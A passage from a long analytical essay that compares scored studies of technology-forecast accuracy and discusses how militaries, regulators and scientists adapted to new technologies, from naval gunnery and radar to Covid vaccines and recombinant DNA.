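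These forecasts erred by being too early, but the study could hardly have found any other kind of error. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 fails only if it hasn't happened by then, and Albright's judges did not score what Kahn and Wiener had left out. The economist John Kay points to one such omission in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), where he argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in transport, materials and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Yet Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were their most accurate, with about 80 percent judged correct. They chose the right innovations in that field even if they did not foresee how far it would go.

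### Forecasts that named a year

Forecasts that each name a year can show whether forecasters are more often too early or too late, which a list with a single deadline cannot. In 2012, Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, assembled a large set of such forecasts for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). She and three colleagues published the results in a journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013).

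The researchers counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's date by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010, for example, succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though they were allowed a wider margin of error. Of nine attributes tested, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. Methods that extended measured trends predicted dates better than expert opinion did.

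Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is the most direct evidence on whether experts tend to predict technologies too late, and it suggests that they do not. But it covers only forecasts that gave a date. A study of this kind would leave out Newcomb, who gave no year for practical flight because he thought it nearly impossible. The finding therefore does not show how often experts wrongly call something impossible.

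### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, reports a much higher success rate. Forecasts scored 0.76 on average, with partial credit for partly correct ones. The study took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted as existing if someone had built a system and qualified it in tests, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally.

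The large difference from Fye and colleagues' 14 percent comes partly from the scoring. Suppose a 1995 forecast said that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast correct because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong because they allow an error of only 7.5 years either way, and the predicted date was 15 years too late. Nearly all the errors that Kott and Perconti could detect were therefore forecasts that expected a technology too soon. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody had forecast, and that missing one of these can be just as serious for an army.

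Kott and Perconti's scores for forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. All three studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than most. In Kott and Perconti's data, the reason could simply be that computing advanced quickly, since fast progress helps a technology meet a deadline. That would not explain the result from Fye and colleagues, who would have marked down a forecast if the technology arrived too soon. Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because computers and communications had long, steady trends in cost and capability, which forecasters could already see in 1967.

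*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in the time of Newcomb and Rutherford with what happened, and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little, if at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters had generally underestimated change, the predictions of no change should have failed more often. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself, so people found it harder to judge importance than feasibility or timing.

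| Study | What counted as correct | Share correct | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | fulfilled, or being fulfilled | under half | no clear direction |
| Albright | judges' average rating at least "good" | about 45% | early (late errors not counted) |
| Fye and colleagues | within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond | early and late equally often |
| Kott and Perconti | working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | mostly early (most late errors not counted) |

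### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies like these to learn how far his foundation could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that they taught him little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90.

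The most serious problem is that almost nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted. A forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy questions, so a score of 76 percent could be impressive or poor. One small study partly avoids this problem. In 1981 its researchers predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

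Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from Mullins on longer-term forecasts, but Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which often produced odd verdicts. A 1972 forecast shows how much this interpretation can matter. It put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, so the forecast overestimated the rise since 1972 by about a quarter. But the level reached 380 in about 2005, and a 30 percent margin allows a 28-year forecast to be off by about eight years, so the forecast would count as a success on timing. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up.

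Forecasters who score themselves tend to report better results than independent judges do. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues were about 67 percent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to be 78 percent accurate. Hines was sobered when he reread Albright's results, which came from independent judges.

### Forecasts that promised too much

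*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the common impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes exceptions such as mobile phones and computers. Some of the best-known optimists were experts forecasting their own fields. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than sixty years later, AI systems can prove new theorems but cannot do most manual jobs. In the late 1950s, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That prediction was wrong only in its timing, as it took about forty years.

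In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He did not say what would generate it, and people still argue about whether he meant fission or fusion. Fission works, but it never made electricity nearly free. Fuel is only a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so customers would still have had to pay for the plants and the grid even if the fuel had been free.

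In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory released about 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet, more than the 2.05 megajoules its lasers had delivered, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2026, half a century after Bhabha's deadline, no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers.

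Forecasts of self-driving cars were more accurate. They were roughly right about when the cars would first work but greatly overestimated how quickly they would spread. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities, but human drivers still did nearly all the world's driving.

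One reason is that a good demonstration reveals little about rare failures. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing that the cars are at least as safe as people by this measure would take

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

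without a single death. A company can impress journalists with a tiny fraction of that.

These four examples are no more representative than a list of sceptics would be, but they show that forecasts by experts and builders can be decades too early as well as decades too late.

### Two quotations without a source

Some of the best-known evidence that experts underestimate new technologies is not genuine. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. A likely origin is a shareholders' meeting in 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for a new machine, the IBM 701. The company had expected five orders and got 18. IBM had underestimated demand, but only for one model with about twenty possible customers, and it discovered the mistake within a single trip.

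There is no known record of Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, declaring in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented, though the remark is attributed to him. His report for that year recorded about 3,000 more patents than the year before. The same words appear in a joke that the British magazine *Punch* printed at about that time. A count of failed forecasts that includes such quotations partly reflects which stories people enjoy repeating.

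### The fire alarm argument

In the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses historical cases to argue that people will get no clear signal before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no event to do the same for AGI, because people will always be able to explain away the latest advance.

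Yudkowsky argues that even the people building a technology may think it is far off shortly before they succeed. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and Fermi gave a chain reaction a ten percent chance less than four years before he produced one. Yudkowsky expects outsiders to do worse, because the most advanced project determines when a technology arrives, while most experts know only what is common knowledge in the field. He also argues that experts judge future progress by how hard their work feels today. He estimates that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier, but researchers' work still felt hard because they had moved on to harder problems.

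He also doubts that confident forecasts rest on much thought. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that AI would not score 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast narrowly held. The best systems scored about 70 percent in early 2019 and about 90 percent later that year.

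A survey from the same period gives him better evidence. AI researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave a median of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave only 44. A commenter suggested that the first group had just answered questions about progressively harder jobs and placed each one later than the last. That would help explain the gap, but it would still mean that the order of the questions had moved the answer by decades.

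### What two cases can show

Another commenter pointed out that a long expected wait just before an event need not be a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a one should always expect 20 more rolls on average, even immediately before the one appears. In the same way, a technology with a 2 percent chance of arriving each year has an expected wait of 50 years. Its chance of arriving within two years is

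1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 percent.

About two of fifty such technologies would arrive that soon even if every forecaster had judged the odds perfectly. Someone who later looked for examples could find those two and conclude that the forecasters had been foolish.

Fermi's estimate fits this explanation well, because one in ten events with a ten percent chance should happen, and he changed his mind once he saw evidence of neutrons from fission. Wright's remark fits less well, since he seems to have meant that flight would definitely take fifty years. But he made it after a disappointing season of gliding, and people know about it only because he told the story in 1908, after he had succeeded, whereas builders who said "fifty years" and were right had less reason to tell anyone.

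Yudkowsky does not claim that a forecast of fifty years means success is near. His point is that builders say the same thing in either case, so their doubts reveal almost nothing about the date. Testing this requires knowing how often builders call a technology distant when it is near and how often they do so when it really is distant. Suppose that one technology in ten is less than five years away, and that builders call 90 percent of the truly distant ones distant. If they also say this about 90 percent of the near ones, hearing it changes nothing, and the chance that the technology is near stays at 10 percent. If they say it about only 30 percent of the near ones, the chance falls to

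0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 4 percent.

The examples of Wright and Fermi show that people building a technology sometimes say it is far off when it is near, but two selected cases cannot show whether this happens 30 or 90 percent of the time. Estimating that would require a list of many technologies and what their builders said five years before success, which Yudkowsky does not provide.

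The scored studies support part of his argument. Most dated forecasts failed even with a generous margin, so a confident claim that AGI is thirty years away deserves little trust. But the failed forecasts were too early as often as they were too late, and Simon, who helped build early AI, thought success was much closer than it was. Doubts about long timelines are therefore not a reason to trust short ones. One-year AI forecasts have been considerably more accurate, as those for the 2025 benchmarks show.

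### Whether people need an alarm

Katja Grace (2021) replied to the other half of the essay, about how people respond to danger. She agrees that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious in company, but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even while an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking people who have not noticed the fire, or because someone in authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

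People also act on many dangers without an alarm. Scientists restricted early genetic engineering after a few of them raised concerns and others argued back. Governments began to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 scientific report, which followed years of work by smaller groups. Grace thinks concern usually builds as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment, so nobody has to choose between acting at once and waiting for a signal that will never come.

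Her examples are also selected cases, and she admits that this process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI. They are still a fair answer to Yudkowsky's claim that people never act without an alarm, because a single counterexample refutes it. Showing what people usually do would require a count. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also fit her account, since both companies stopped work over particular incidents without any general agreement that AGI was near. Yudkowsky could reply that the harm had already happened by then.

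## What lets institutions adapt in time

An accurate forecast helps only if someone with authority acts on it. Some institutions have refused to believe in technologies that already worked, while others have used them sooner than most experts thought possible. Most theories about the difference come from military history, where a slow response can lose a war.

### Gunnery in the US Navy

The historian Elting Morison (1950) studied a simple change in how sailors aimed their guns. Before 1898, a naval gunner set his gun at the angle for the estimated range, then waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. He had to start firing slightly early to allow for his reaction time. If a ship rolls through five degrees in ten seconds, the point of aim at 1,600 yards moves up or down by about 14 yards a second. A gunner who misjudged the moment by a third of a second would miss a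 target 25 feet high.

In 1898 Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed that his most accurate gunner was turning the elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gears on his guns so that every gunner could do this easily. He also remounted the telescopic sights so that they no longer jumped back into the gunner's eye with each shot. After daily practice, his crews could keep their guns on the target as the ship rolled, a method called continuous-aim firing.

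American naval gunnery improved greatly, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain. In 1899 five American ships fired at an old lightship for five minutes each from 1,600 yards and hit it twice in total, both times in the sails. Six years later one gunner scored 15 hits in a minute at the same range. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because it compares a whole squadron with one gunner who was probably exceptional. Morison puts the overall gain in accuracy at about 3,000 percent in six years. Destroyer History Foundation's *RAdm. William S. Sims* uses a different measure, the effectiveness of American fire, and gives a gain of 500 percent, or a sixfold improvement.

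William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and sent 13 reports about it to Washington over two years. Officials filed the first ones and forgot them. When Sims began sending copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's guns, answered that continuous-aim firing was impossible. In its experiments, five men could not move a gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

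But the bureau had run the experiments on land. At sea, the barrel's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gunner needs much less force. Some American ships were already using the method when the bureau declared it impossible.

Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice. The Bureau of Ordnance was preparing new sights by the autumn of 1903, according to a summary of Admiral Henry Taylor's letter to Roosevelt. By 1905 continuous-aim firing was standard in the navy, according to the radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, seven years after Scott first showed that it worked.

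Morison thinks the officials honestly disbelieved the results, but were also attached to their own equipment and to the navy's way of life. They sensed that better gunnery would upset that way of life, and it did. Gunnery officers, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became powerful and began to win promotion.

The officials had some reason for their doubts. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, and the navy had just won a war with the old method, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Bureaus also receive many bad proposals, and historians rarely write about the ones officials were right to reject. The bureau had much less excuse for not running a trial at sea, which would have cost little and settled the question.

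### Outsiders and senior officers

The naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan claimed that no military service can reform itself, and Morison thought the Sims affair supported him. The political scientist Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* similarly argues that armed forces prefer offensive doctrines and resist disruptive change, so civilian leaders have to push them to change, often with the help of a maverick officer. Stephen Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, credits senior officers instead. In his account, they form a new idea of how to fight, then create a career path on which younger officers can win promotion by mastering it.

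Both men used the air defence of Britain as evidence. In the summer of 1940, fighters directed by radar defeated the German air force in the Battle of Britain, although the Royal Air Force (RAF) had long favoured bombers. John Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* examined who had made the important decisions.

| Date | Decision | Who pushed for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | one commander for all of London's air defences | the War Cabinet, after German raids |
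| 1923 | 17 fighter squadrons in a force of 52 | RAF officers, whose chief had proposed 13 |
| 1934 | 28 fighter squadrons in a force of 75 | Neville Chamberlain, against the RAF chief's advice |
| 1934–35 | a search for earlier warning, leading to radar | RAF officers and scientists |
| 1937 | priority for fighters over bombers | Thomas Inskip, a minister |

Alexander concludes that the defences worked because ministers wanted them and because the RAF had kept its expertise since the First World War. The record supports him, though as an RAF officer he may be inclined to credit his own service. Ministers could not have produced that expertise in 1937 by spending more. The RAF had practised every part of the system except radar for more than a decade, and in the 1931 exercises its fighters intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids. But in 1934 the RAF's chief saw no need for more than 17 fighter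 squadrons, so without Chamberlain the experts would have had far fewer aircraft to direct.

The long practice also showed the RAF that it needed earlier warning of attacks. Its planners had left about 35 miles between the coast and the main fighter zone to give fighters time to take off and climb. A bomber flying at 100 miles an hour took 21 minutes to cross the gap, but one flying at 200 took only half as long. By 1933 commanders knew that observers on the ground could no longer give enough warning. When scientists offered radar in 1935, the RAF already knew why it needed it and had a control system that could use the information. By 1940 radar could detect high-flying aircraft about 100 miles away, half an hour's flight at 200 miles an hour.

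American aircraft carriers fit Rosen's theory better. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau from 1921 to 1933, wanted ambitious officers to be able to fly without ruining their careers. From 1926 only officers qualified in aviation could command a carrier, so the navy had experienced aviators in senior posts when it needed them in 1941. Even here Congress helped by writing the requirement into law.

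Rosen expected such changes to take about a generation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen’s “New Ways of War”* (2014). Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, objects in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that his country needed only about two years. Soldiers and volunteers first flew commercial drones against the Russian invasion of 2022, and in February 2024 Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces.

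That history contradicts Rosen's timetable but supports his mechanism, since a separate branch gives drone specialists a career. Robert Brovdi, who had built one of the most successful drone units, took command of the branch in 2025. Ukraine could also adapt faster than a peacetime navy because its soldiers learned within hours whether a new tactic worked, and a cheap drone takes far less time to build than a carrier.

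A president or senior officer who can force through a good reform can also force through a bad one. Kuo (2021) points out that theories of military innovation try to explain what produces major change and usually assume that the change is beneficial. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions to fight on nuclear battlefields, but it found the new structure unsuitable for other kinds of war and abandoned it within a few years.

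### Who can adopt an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country or group adopts an innovation depends on whether it has the money to buy or build the technology and can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Continuous-aim firing was cheap, so a lack of money cannot explain why the US Navy resisted it.

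Horowitz also tested the theory on suicide bombing, which takes little money but may be hard for an established group to accept. Among 233 terrorist groups, he found that younger ones were more likely to adopt it, and took this as evidence that they were more flexible.

Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response*, dispute that result. Horowitz had counted a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had broken up long before, so two groups that each lasted a year could count as 1 and 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some may have formed because their founders already wanted to use the tactic. Gilli and Gilli then added a measure of how much a group stood to gain from suicide bombing, based on how many armoured vehicles its enemy had. In seven of their nine models, the effect of organisation was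 no longer statistically significant.

Horowitz replied that tanks are a poor guide to the police stations and bases that bombers usually attack. This is a fair criticism of Gilli and Gilli's measure, but his own is still flawed. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisational obstacles matter in general, and have found that these obstacles slow the spread of military drones. Their best point is that a group may be able to adopt an innovation but not want to, as with the atomic bomb in West Germany and Japan.

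### Early ignorance and late control

Governments also have to control technologies that other people adopt. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a government could easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

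American garages began to sell leaded petrol in 1923 because the added lead made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the next year public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the population. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. By the time researchers had strong evidence of harm, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around lead. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

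The second half of Collingridge's dilemma fits this history well, but the first half fits only partly, because experts suspected the harm within two years but lacked proof. The committee allowed sales to continue without requiring the sellers to prove that the fumes were safe. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, and looking for errors early.

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call it the pacing problem when technologies change faster than the rules that govern them. As with nuclear weapons, the length of the lag depends on which rule one counts as the response.

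| First demonstration | Rule or regulator | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | British law allowing bans on flying over certain areas, 1911 | about 7 years |
| Powered flight, 1903 | American law on licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft, 1926 | about 22 years |
| Birth after in vitro fertilisation, 1978 | British licensing authority, 1991 | 13 years |

Some of these lags were not failures. The United States had little commercial flying to regulate before the 1920s, and British fertility clinics worked under a voluntary licensing body from 1985. The cases are also a biased sample, because lawyers study technologies that needed new rules. Many other technologies need none, since existing laws on fraud, negligence or product safety already cover them.

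### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 governments and companies developed Covid-19 vaccines faster than most experts thought possible. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January. In March Anthony Fauci, head of the US government's institute for infectious diseases, said that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Paul Offit, a co-inventor of a rotavirus vaccine, thought even that was ridiculously optimistic. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared.

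People often compare this with the mumps vaccine, which took nearly five years rather than the supposed four. Maurice Hilleman took a sample of the virus from his sick daughter in March 1963, and the vaccine received its licence in December 1967.

Much of the work behind the Covid vaccines was finished before the disease appeared. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the molecule so that it did not provoke a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers had learned to deliver such molecules inside tiny drops of fat.

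Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses after the outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. They knew that a vaccine should imitate the spike protein on the virus's surface, but the spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell. By 2017 they had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids held it in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. They made the same change to the new virus's spike, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a design two days after the sequence appeared. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later.

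Money was available early as well. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines against diseases that might cause the next epidemic. It announced its first grants for Covid vaccines on 23 January 2020.

Other measures were new or were used on a new scale. Companies normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, and build factories only when they expect approval. In 2020 they overlapped the stages and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took over much of the financial risk. In July the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

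Governments also backed several vaccines at once. Suppose that each of six candidates has a one-in-three chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91 percent.

The vaccine candidates' chances of success were not independent, because nearly all the leading ones used the spike protein, though the teams delivered it in different ways. Several candidates failed, including one from the University of Queensland that CEPI had funded in January.

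Emergency authorisation was only partly an improvisation. American regulators had held the power since 2004, but in 2020 they had to decide how much evidence a vaccine for healthy people needed. They asked for at least 50 percent effectiveness and about two months of safety data after the last dose. In Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 people divided equally, 162 who received a placebo fell ill with Covid but only 8 who received the vaccine did. The vaccine had therefore prevented

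1 − 8/162 ≈ 95 percent

of cases.

The scientists were also lucky that most people recover from Covid with some immunity, which gave them a natural response to copy in a vaccine. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine against the AIDS virus ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, none has been approved, despite enormous spending.

Some of the same institutions did badly at testing. In early February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a test with a faulty component. The government had also declared an emergency, using the same legal power that later sped up vaccines, and this meant that hospitals and universities could no longer use their own tests without the regulator's authorisation. The requirement slowed testing, and the regulator did not relax it until 29 February.

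South Korea found its first case of COVID-19 at almost the same time as the United States. After handling MERS poorly in 2015, it had changed its law so that companies' tests could be used quickly in an emergency. By early March 2020 it had tested more than 100,000 people, while the United States had tested only a few thousand. Korean officials had prepared for the stage of an epidemic they had handled badly before, while American officials had concentrated more on vaccines.

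Distribution was slow too. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Whether control comes later than capability

A rule usually follows the first demonstration of whatever it governs, so it is more useful to ask whether control arrives before serious harm or widespread use than whether it lags behind the new capability. The vaccines might suggest that institutions acquire a capability faster than they learn to control it, and the history of nuclear weapons supports that view, since the first general treaty against their spread took almost 25 years.

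Genetic engineering is the best-known case of institutions adapting to a new technology in time. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two different viruses. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put combined DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Other biologists worried that someone might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments for this reason.

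In July 1974, eight months after Cohen and Boyer published their main result, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines based on this approach for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and, for riskier work, required weakened bacteria that had little chance of surviving outside a laboratory.

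The NIH issued the guidelines less than four years after Berg's experiment and six years before the first medicine made this way, human insulin, went on sale. It began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without the feared accidents. This was close to what Collingridge would recommend, because strict rules at the start did little harm and officials could loosen them as they learned more.

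But the biologists had an unusually easy task. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and no company yet earned anything from it. The leading AI companies of 2026 had large revenues and close competitors, so they had far more to lose from a pause. The danger also proved much smaller than some biologists had feared, so nobody knows how well the guidelines would have contained a dangerous organism.

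The guidelines also did not reach everyone. While American biologists were debating containment, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to make biological weapons with the same techniques. It had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.
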